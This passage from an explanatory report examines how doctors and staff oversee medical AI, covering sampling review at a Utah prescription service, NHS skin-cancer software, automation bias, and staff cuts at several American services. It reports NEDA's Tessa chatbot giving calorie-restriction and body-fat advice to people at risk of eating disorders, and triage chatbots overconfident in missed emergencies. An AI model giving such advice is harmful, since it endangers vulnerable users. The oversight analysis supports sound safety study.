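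Suppose the service reaches phase three and handles 2,000 renewals a month, of which 1%, or 20, are wrong. If a doctor reviews a 5% sample, or 100 renewals, there is a 37% chance that it includes none of the wrong ones (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If she recognises only 70% of the errors in the sample, the chance that she finds none rises to about 50%.

Sampling works better over several months. If the doctor recognises every error, the chance that three such samples in a row miss the problem is about 5%. But if only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the first error will take about ten months on average to appear in a sample, and by then about 20 patients will have had a wrong decision.

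A fixed percentage is a poor rule for sampling because a sample's power to detect errors depends on the number of cases in it. If the service handled only 200 renewals a month, a 5% sample would be ten cases. With an error rate of 1%, a sample that small would contain no errors about 90% of the time. A small service should keep reviewing every case, while a very large one could learn a lot from a sample of less than 5%.

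Software does make repeated mistakes easier to find. Doctronic has to log every step of the AI's decisions. If a doctor finds that the AI missed an interaction between two drugs, the company can search all its past renewals for the same pair and contact the patients. A supervisor who finds a counsellor's mistake in one recording cannot search the others this way.

Reviewing a prescription after it is issued comes too late to prevent an error, but how much that matters to the patient depends on the delay. If a doctor notices a wrong renewal the next morning, she can cancel it at the pharmacy or phone the patient, who may have taken only one more tablet of a drug they were already taking. If she finds it in a monthly sample, the patient may have finished the bottle. The state has promised that phase-two reviews will happen "soon after" each prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline.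 Nolla's daily review is better because it limits the delay.

### Skin cancer checks without a second reader

England's National Health Service (NHS) has gone further than Utah with DERM, software from Skin Analytics that assesses moles and other skin marks for signs of cancer. A member of staff photographs the mark through a magnifying lens attached to a phone. DERM refers anything suspicious to a dermatologist and identifies marks that look harmless enough for the patient to be discharged. At first, a dermatologist also checked the photographs of patients DERM would have discharged. Some hospitals, including Chelsea and Westminster in London, have dropped this second read, so a patient can be discharged without a doctor having looked at her mole.

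The hospitals had far more evidence for that step than Utah will have after 1,250 patients, because DERM had assessed many thousands of people while dermatologists were still checking. Skin Analytics reports that well over 99% of DERM's all-clears are correct. That is reassuring for a patient who gets one, but it is a weaker indication of what share of cancers the software misses, because most people referred for a suspicious mole don't have cancer.

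Suppose 500 of 10,000 referred patients have skin cancer, and the software detects 95% of the cancers and clears 60% of the healthy patients. It will send home 5,700 healthy people and 25 with cancer. More than 99.5% of its all-clears are correct, but it has missed one cancer in 20. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many cancers a dermatologist would have missed, and on whether the 25 are melanomas, which can spread quickly, or slow-growing cancers that a doctor can treat later.

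In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, said hospitals could use DERM for three years while gathering more evidence. One gap in the evidence was how well DERM works on black and brown skin, which was rare in the studies. This is a reasonable compromise for a service with long queues for dermatologists, if hospitals do collect the evidence.

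The most important evidence will come from the patients DERM discharges. Doctors don't usually remove a harmless-looking mole to test it, so while the second read was in place, all-clears were usually checked against a dermatologist's opinion of the same pictures. Hospitals that drop the second read lose even this check. Doctronic's patients return within 90 days for another renewal and interview, but a patient whose mole has been given the all-clear has no reason to return until it changes, which may take months or years.

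Hospitals can deal with this by matching their lists of discharged patients against the national cancer registry, one year later and again after several years. They could also keep a dermatologist reading a random sample of the all-clears, which would reveal a sudden fault much sooner. The registry, though, can also reveal cancers that both the software and a dermatologist would have missed in the photograph.

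## Whether human reviewers catch an AI's errors

Doctronic's pilot in Utah and the NHS's use of DERM both began with doctors checking the software's decisions, on the assumption that a doctor would notice a bad one. That assumption is fairly safe when a supervisor checks a lay counsellor's work, because the supervisor has usually treated far more patients and can listen to the session. But a doctor reviewing an AI may be less accurate than the software, and often sees only the information it collected.

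### Doctors who see wrong advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias leads doctors to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the software did not flag them (errors of omission).

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested how far wrong AI advice misleads doctors who have been taught to evaluate it critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors, all of whom had received this teaching in a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They were free to ignore ChatGPT's suggestions, but about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the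 cases.

Doctors given sound suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for those given the planted errors. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so if they did equally well on those, the gap on the faulty cases was nearly 30 percentage points. Training did not prevent the problem, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced it, because every doctor took the course.

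*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines when doctors defer to an AI. Each of 46 doctors in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

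In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors who thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs 8 times out of 23. The sample is small, but citations, which should make an answer easier to check, may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased advice either.

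In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews two experiments with mammograms. In one, 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In the other, ten NHS readers detected 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but 39% of the same cancers when using software that had missed them. Both experiments included far more errors than a clinic would normally see, so they show that readers have a bias toward accepting AI output, but not how much harm it does in practice.

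In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A psychologist has little reason to defer to a lay counsellor he supervises, but he may well defer to software with a record of outperforming him.

Other studies found smaller or less certain effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) compared Spanish doctors who could see an AI's suggestions with doctors who couldn't. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see them did so 38.8% of the time,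 because hard cases mislead people as well as software. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the tool's maker.

Evidence from real hospitals is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs from a health system that had introduced software to flag such clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patients' death rates barely changed, which is reassuring, but the study does not establish which explanation is correct.

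### Whether doctors lose their skills

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the task without the software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced AI to spot growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

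This was an observational study of 1,443 procedures, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. Allowing for chance, their odds of finding such a polyp could have fallen by up to 24%, while the Polish study estimated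 a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. However, the two studies counted different growths, and neither was randomised.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that in a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors, those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in procedures without AI, while the others showed no significant change. A letter about the same study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI, perhaps because the software draws attention to trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, so this too needs a randomized trial.

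The evidence that AI erodes skill in colonoscopy is therefore weak. But the doctors in all three studies kept doing colonoscopies themselves. Someone who spends years approving an AI's prescription renewals without interviewing the patients gets much less practice.

### The hours that review takes

If an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and clinicians spend three minutes reviewing each one, the review takes 50 hours a day. That would require eight or nine clinicians, each reviewing for six hours. Three minutes may be enough to check a prescription renewal, but it is short for a full consultation.

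Suppose also that 5% of the decisions are wrong and that the clinicians catch 70% of these errors. If the service cuts the review time to one minute per decision, it needs only about 17 hours of clinicians' time, but the clinicians might catch 40% of the errors instead.

| Time per decision | Clinician-hours a day | Errors caught, of 50 | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50 | 35 | 15 |
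| 1 minute | 17 | 20 | 30 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The faster review lets through twice as many errors, although the service can still say that a clinician approves every decision. The slower review takes 33 more hours and catches 15 more errors, or about one for every two extra hours. The extra time is worth spending if the errors are missed bleeds, but not if they are unnecessary blood tests.

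The catch rates are invented, and the evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the pathology experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it under pressure, their mistakes were larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Clinicians would probably also correct fewer mistakes if they could approve with one button but had to fill in a long form to object.

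Careful review is harder to sustain when the software makes fewer errors. If only 1% of decisions are wrong, a clinician who spends three minutes on each will come across an error about once every five hours. At that rate, the slower review takes about 11 hours for each extra error caught.

### One fault, many patients

Lay counsellors usually make different mistakes from one another. One may avoid asking about suicide, while another runs out of time and skips the homework. A client who sees a different counsellor next time has a fair chance of avoiding the first one's mistake. If each counsellor misses a warning sign in 5% of cases, and their misses are unrelated, two in a row will both miss it in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05).

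If a chatbot misses a sign because of how it works, a second conversation with it may well miss the sign again, so the chance that both miss it can be close to 5%. The misses may also mostly affect one group of patients, such as people who describe their distress as physical pain. A second program built on the same model may share the fault.

Counsellors' errors are also partly correlated, since they learn from the same manual and trainer. But a hospital system can spread a fault much further. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

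In another case, an algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Health services spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness instead of cost raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor checking one patient's score could not have seen this bias. To find it, someone has to compare results across many patients, which is a different job from approving decisions.

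Reviewers can also be wrong in the same cases as the AI. The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Before seeing the AI's answers, the doctors were right in 52% of those 92 decisions, compared with 73% of the rest, so they would have caught only about half of the AI's errors even if they had never deferred to it. After seeing its answers, they were right in 31 of the 92, or 34%.

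### When the AI does better alone

If software is right more often than the doctor, a doctor who overrules it will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let e be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of the AI's right decisions that she changes to wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

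e × c > (1 − e) × w

In the example of 1,000 decisions, suppose the reviewer wrongly overrules 2% of the AI's correct decisions, adding 19 errors a day. The three-minute review still helps, because it removes 35 errors. The one-minute review removes 20, so 17 hours of work prevent a net one error. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, even the three-minute review does harm, because it removes 7 errors and adds about 20.

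In experiments, doctors using an AI have done worse than the AI alone. The AI in the dermatology study was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who used it. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, but finished with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. Vedadi and colleagues found that doctors' edits to AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better.

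*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together improved on the person's result by about half a standard deviation when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse by about the same amount when the AI was better.

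Three other medical studies show a similar pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors GPT-4 for difficult written cases. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of test with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss the case with them. *RareLens* (2026) tested a system for rare diseases and counted how often each group handled the whole case successfully.

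| Study | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Difficult written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Difficult written cases | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions in dermatology | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| *RareLens* | Rare diseases, from start to finish | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

*RareLens* reports the most striking recent result in favour of AI alone: doctors using the system succeeded less than half as often as the system did by itself. But the study covers diseases that most doctors rarely or never see, and the system still failed in nearly four cases out of five. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's lead over doctors who used it could be due to chance.

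The best evidence for keeping a clinician involved comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard two readers. False alarms were no more common, and the reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez. The trial involved real patients and was far larger than the others. However, it had no group in which the AI read alone, so it shows that radiologists can safely do less, but not that their remaining work is necessary.

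Doctors may also have more to contribute to treatment than to diagnosis. In the Boston trial of AMIE, raters found clinicians' treatment plans more practical than the AI's. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a doctor who accepted an AI's useful suggestions about tests but rejected its advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirming test.

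*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, helps explain the difference. In its model, how much a person and an AI gain from working together depends on how much their information overlaps. Written cases give both the same facts, which removes the main advantage of a doctor who can examine the patient or has known her for years. The experiments are therefore poor evidence for removing that doctor, but much better evidence against relying on a remote reviewer who reads only the AI's notes, as Doctronic's reviewers largely do.

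Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. A reviewer who adds 19 unnecessary appointments and prevents one death may be worth having. A service should therefore find out which errors its reviewers catch and which they add before it decides whether to rely on them.

### Judgement before advice

One remedy is to have clinicians reach their own conclusions before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared this order with the reverse. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

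This is weak evidence against deciding first, because the method is meant to protect against bad advice and the researchers did not plant any errors. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that when specialists decided first and then stuck to their diagnosis, it was right more often than wrong. But the dermatologists also decided first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the AI.

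The AI has to reach its conclusion independently too. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who decided before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the chat. Judging from the transcripts, these answers appear to have influenced the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. A service can avoid it by storing the AI's answer before the clinician enters hers.

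Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer is also slow. The doctors in that trial took an average of 688 seconds per case. At that pace, 1,000 decisions would take about 190 clinician-hours, almost four times as many as the three-minute reviews would. Deciding first is more practical for a small sample, where it would show how often clinicians and the AI disagree when neither has seen the other's answer.

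### Planted test cases

A service can also slip cases with known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many she catches. Airports do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Twenty planted cases would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 70% of errors from one who catches 40%, since the first would catch about 14 and the second about 8. The service must ensure that no planted decision can reach a pharmacy or a patient.

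The trial in Pakistan and the mammogram experiments used planted errors to measure how easily AI misleads doctors, so the method works as a test. These studies did not examine whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert. Even if used only as a test, planted errors would improve on Sánchez's suggestion of monitoring how often clinicians overrule the AI. A falling override rate, like that of the radiologists checking for blood clots, can mean either that the software is good or that nobody is checking it.

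### Review of the doubtful cases

Reviewers would have more time for each case if they saw only the ones the AI was most likely to get wrong. The best evidence for this approach comes from the MASAI trial, in which software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read each of the highest-risk mammograms, and one read each of the rest. The trial's good results therefore came from a design that gave more human attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

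A conversational AI needs some equivalent of that score. Its stated confidence may not be good enough, since the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test reported high confidence in every emergency they under-triaged. Citations look more promising. On 192 questions in the dermatology study, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The unsupported answers, a fifth of the total, contained 13 of the 24 errors.

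If software could sort 1,000 decisions as well as the doctors in the study did, a clinician could spend three minutes on each of the 200 most doubtful. If she caught 70% of the errors in those 200, she would find about 19 of the 50 total errors in ten hours. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions for one minute each would take 17 hours and find only slightly more. But software might sort them less well than the doctors did. The clinician should also check some of the well-supported answers at random, because nearly half of the errors were among them, and doctors were most likely to accept those errors.

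## Services where automation replaced staff

Several American services have cut staff or taken decisions away from them, or announced plans to, without publishing any check comparable to the doctors' reviews in Utah and England. There is good evidence that patients were harmed in one of these services, home care in Arkansas. A charity's chatbot gave dangerous advice, but nobody has shown that it injured a user. In two recent hospital cases, harm to patients is so far only feared.

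### The eating disorders helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. People with anorexia, bulimia and similar illnesses could call or send online messages to get information and help finding treatment. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at any one time. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Many volunteers had recovered from an eating disorder. The service was a form of lay care, in which paid staff oversaw volunteers without professional qualifications.

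NEDA's helpline was already in trouble before NEDA closed it. Contacts more than doubled during the pandemic, and more of them came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. One volunteer described an 11-year-old girl who was harming herself and whose parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders. Staff burned out and left. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply to a message.

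On 27 March 2023, the paid staff told NEDA they had voted to form a union. Four days later, NEDA told them on a call that their jobs would end in June. In a recording of the call, the board chair spoke of "a transition to Tessa", a chatbot, around the start of June.

NEDA denied that the union influenced its decision. Its managers said that the charity now had a legal duty to report abuse and self-harm, which raised its insurance costs, and that volunteers without crisis training should not handle emergencies. They said people in crisis should contact the 988 line instead. Former workers called the decision blatantly anti-union (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*). The timing is suspicious, but the delays and emergencies were real and began before the union, so the evidence does not settle NEDA's motive.

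NEDA also denied that Tessa was a replacement, saying the chatbot was a separate programme with a different purpose. The two services did differ, since Tessa taught a course and the helpline answered whatever people asked. But the chair had told the staff about a "transition" to Tessa, and volunteers received an email saying the charity would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology. The distinction would have made little difference to someone who came to NEDA's website in June wanting to talk.

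### How Tessa's answers changed

Tessa began in 2018 as a careful research project, with money from NEDA and a team led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis. The team wanted to reach some of the 80% of people with eating disorders who never get formal treatment. Tessa led users through a several-week course on body image that drew on cognitive behavioural therapy. It was rule-based, so every reply came from a limited set that people had written in advance.

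In a trial that Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues published in 2022, 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used the chatbot or went on a waiting list. At three and six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more among the chatbot's users. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but even a small effect can be worthwhile in a free programme that reaches many people.

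Tessa's replies were fixed in advance, but they could still do harm when sent at the wrong moment. WHYY reports that the researchers found the chatbot sometimes praised answers that were cause for concern. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and the chatbot congratulated the user on their hard work. In this case people were reading the conversations, and they corrected some of the faults.

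Cass, the company that ran Tessa, told NPR that a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature using generative AI, which composes new replies. Cass said its contract with NEDA allowed this, but NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved it. In late May 2023, Fitzsimmons-Craft was still telling reporters that Tessa could not "go off the rails", which was a fair description of the version her team had built and tested.

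Sharon Maxwell, an outside user and activist who had had an eating disorder, discovered the problem when she tried Tessa, and she published its responses. Tessa had recommended counting calories and aiming for a daily deficit of up to 1,000 calories, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. It also suggested that she buy skin calipers to measure her body fat, and told her where to find them. Maxwell wrote that everything Tessa suggested had contributed to her illness.

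Maxwell says NEDA officials first called her claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post when she sent screenshots. Morris reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, then got similar advice from the chatbot. NEDA took Tessa offline within days, around the time it was due to take over. NEDA's statement did not say whether people would answer the helpline again.

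Two people independently received the dangerous advice and kept the evidence, so it is well established. Dieting and calorie counting can set off or worsen an eating disorder, which makes this a serious failure for a service meant for people at risk of one. No source describes a user who became ill after following the advice, and no one has measured what happened to people who would have used the helpline. Volunteers feared that some of them would have nobody else to talk to. The conversations they described make this plausible, but it is unconfirmed.

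NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen such advice before. By the rule of thumb for events that never occur in a sample, 2,500 conversations without such advice would suggest a true rate below about 1 in 800. But this estimate holds only if somebody read all the conversations and they all took place with the altered version. Counting complaints is a poor substitute for reading the conversations, because a person with an eating disorder may welcome advice on losing weight and not report it.

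Almost every part of the supervision layer had failed or gone by then. The generative feature had loosened the limits on the chatbot's task. The competence test was good, but it applied to the earlier version. The staff who had overseen the volunteers were losing their jobs, and whatever review Cass and NEDA carried out had not caught the fault before Maxwell did. NEDA could still switch the chatbot off, and did so quickly once it accepted that the reports were true.

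### Home care hours in Arkansas

Through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, Arkansas pays for helpers who bathe, dress and feed people with disabilities in their own homes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person, went through a long questionnaire and used her judgement to decide how many hours of help they needed. After that, nurses still visited and asked the questions, but a formula set the hours. It used about 60 of the answers to sort people into about two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

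The formula replaced a clinician's judgement with software, and the courts examined the results more closely than in any of the later cases. It did not learn from data or write text, and few people today would call it AI.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of help a week. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that a nurse entered Dobbs's answers into a computer and her allowance fell to 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. The nurse could not change the result. Among the people who sued in state court, the average cut was 43%.

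The state reasonably argued that two nurses could give different hours to people with the same needs, whereas a formula would treat them alike. Some people did receive more help under the new method. But a formula can also be unfair if it omits something important. One assessor recorded that a man who was missing a foot had no foot problems. A nurse using her judgement would have taken the missing foot into account.

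The software also contained mistakes. Its supplier had used a version of the formula that left out diabetes-related problems and had miscoded cerebral palsy. According to Lecher, the cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The mistakes emerged only when lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the cuts and experts had to explain the calculations. Like the clinicians who received the faulty sepsis alerts, the nurses saw only one person's result at a time.

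A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's letters had not properly explained the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the state from using the formula on the people who had sued. They had given evidence of going without food, staying in soiled clothes, missing treatments and facing a greater risk of falling because nobody was there to help. In 2018 a state judge barred the formula altogether because Arkansas had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. The state switched systems in 2019.

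The harm here is much better established than in the other cases, because the courts heard sworn evidence of it and a higher court accepted that it was serious enough to justify stopping the cuts. The rulings concerned notice and procedure, and did not forbid a state to set hours by formula.

The Arkansas case also shows that keeping a nurse present can preserve very little supervision. The nurse could still see that the answer was wrong, but she had no authority to correct it and no one to pass the case to. The person receiving care could escalate the case by appealing, but it is hard to appeal well against a decision nobody has explained. In practice, people had to go through a lawyer to reach someone with more authority.

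### Twelve nursing posts in the Bronx

Montefiore Medical Center, a large hospital in the Bronx, cut 12 nursing posts in July 2026. The nurses worked in utilization review, arguing to insurers that patients' care was medically necessary. For example, if an insurer normally pays for three days in hospital after an operation but a patient needs five, the nurse searches the chart for the reason, such as a fever and an abnormal blood test, and sends the evidence to the insurer. If the insurer still refuses to pay for the extra days, the nurse appeals.

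When the nurses returned from a 41-day strike in February, they had to start using a tool from the company Datavant that shortens the process of sending patients' information to insurers. Prism (2026) reports that they expected it to help only with the backlog from the strike, but management told them to keep using it afterwards. Letters dated 28 May then gave them 45 days' notice. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, had worked at Montefiore for 39 years.

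Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says AI has replaced them. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) warns that software may drop complicated cases, so that a patient never gets approval for an operation. Shuler asked the hospital to stop the layoffs and keep a licensed nurse on the final review.

Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading", according to the Bronx Times article *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). A spokesperson told the newspaper that the technology was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". The hospital also said it was always investing in technology to improve care, but did not say who would now do the nurses' work. One nurse, Ajita Mathew, said managers had told the nurses that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send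 them to the insurer, but she could not tell whether that meant a nurse or a machine.

The hospital's description may well be accurate for most of the paperwork, since copying a test result from a chart to a form doesn't need a nurse. But the nurses say they also decided which results mattered and which refusals to fight. Those decisions are clinical judgements even if the nurse never meets the patient. Shuler said most of their cases were complex and did not "fit a template". According to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), her job also involved difficult discussions about medication changes and discharge plans.

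No source documents a patient at Montefiore who lost care because of the change. The established losses are the nurses' jobs and their experience. The hospital has a financial reason to notice if the new process works badly, because an insurer's refusal can leave the hospital unpaid. That protects patients only partly, since a patient whose operation is never approved may suffer a great deal while the hospital loses little money. Montefiore could settle much of the argument by publishing how often insurers refused claims, how often it appealed and how often it won, before and after July.

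Nurses also worried about privacy because Datavant now handles patients' records. The company agreed to pay $900,000 to settle a lawsuit over a 2024 data breach, according to *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to both the hospital and the union's leadership. The union linked Datavant to Palantir, a technology company that works for the immigration authorities. The hospital said the new program had no connection to Palantir, and the Bronx Times could not confirm a direct one.

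### The disputed AI clause

NYSNA announced that it had won safeguards against AI "for the first time" in the contract that ended the strike. Sarah Hughes (2026) reports in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* that if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, Montefiore must meet the union to "avoid those impacts". The nurses have filed a grievance, saying the hospital did not meet them about the change.

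Montefiore's executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. Datavant calls its product an AI platform on its website. Even so, a hospital could truthfully say that a contractor it had hired, not AI, had taken over the work. If a court or arbitrator accepted that argument, an employer could avoid such a clause by buying the software as part of a service.

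The hospital's answer is also poor from a safety standpoint, whether or not the contractor's system counts as AI. An organisation that does not know how a contractor handles its patients' cases can't say what tests the contractor's system has passed or who looks at the cases it gets wrong.

The clause may not save the jobs even if the union wins, because it requires only a meeting, which can end without agreement. *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026), written for the same socialist outlet, reports that the equivalent clause at NewYork-Presbyterian, another hospital in the strike, also requires management only to "meet and discuss, in good faith".

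### Heart monitors in Springfield, Ohio

In November 2026, Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center was preparing to phase out dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens and alert nurses when something looks wrong. The hospital planned to send the data directly to bedside staff instead, which a spokesperson said would "bring critical information closer to the bedside" (Wilkins, 2026, *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*). The spokesperson did not mention AI in that statement, but Wilkins describes the new tools as AI. The union SEIU District 1199 was meeting with hospital administrators to discuss what would happen to the workers.

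The technicians do two jobs that are easy to confuse. They notice dangerous rhythms, and they discard false alarms before these reach a nurse.

Some evidence on the first job comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where technicians watched patients' monitors from a separate site. Cantillon and colleagues (2016) followed about 99,000 patients there over 13 months. In 979 of them, the heart's rhythm or rate changed in the hour before staff called an emergency team. The technicians had accurately alerted the ward about 772 of these patients, or 79%. They also called the emergency team directly for 105 patients, including 27 who went into cardiac arrest. Staff restored circulation in 25 of the 27.

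These are good results for a group so far from the bedside, although the technicians still missed or misreported about one change in five. The study had no comparison group in which nurses received the alarms themselves. An older American study that did make such a comparison (Funk and colleagues, 1997) found no fewer deaths during a period with dedicated monitor watchers than during one without. The only clear benefit was fewer episodes of one dangerous rhythm. We can infer little from such an old study about today's monitors or nurses' workloads, but it is a reason to doubt that removing the technicians must increase deaths.

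False alarms may be the greater risk. Drew and colleagues (2014) had experts check 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms in intensive care, and 89% were false. After enough false alarms, a nurse who is washing another patient may finish before she responds to the next one. Better software could save time by discarding many of the false alarms, as a technician would, and sending the rest straight to the nurse. Software that passed on every alarm would leave her to do the technician's job as well as her own.

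Wilkins also mentions the danger of internet failures, cyberattacks and automation bias. All of these harms are feared, but the source documents no injured patient, and the hospital had not finished making the change. Mercy Health could learn a good deal about the new alerts before it finishes by running them while the technicians are still watching and counting what each catches that the other misses. The NHS did something similar with its skin cancer software for a long time.

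### The nurses who stay

Removing one group of staff usually changes the work of another. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, AI Now Institute, November 2026) looks at this from the nurses' side. It opens with Susan, an invented nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. During a night shift she meets at least eight kinds of AI. A scheduling system assigned her the shift, and nobody she asked could override it. While she is with one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts to send her to another who might fall. She checks AI-written summaries for mistakes, and an old man throws his shoe at a screen on which an AI nurse is explaining his discharge.

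Wells and Park built their list of tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined it in a workshop. They studied three in detail: a scheduling system, a patient-monitoring device, and Epic's charting software. They excluded older scoring tools that add up points by fixed rules, so they would probably have excluded the Arkansas formula too.

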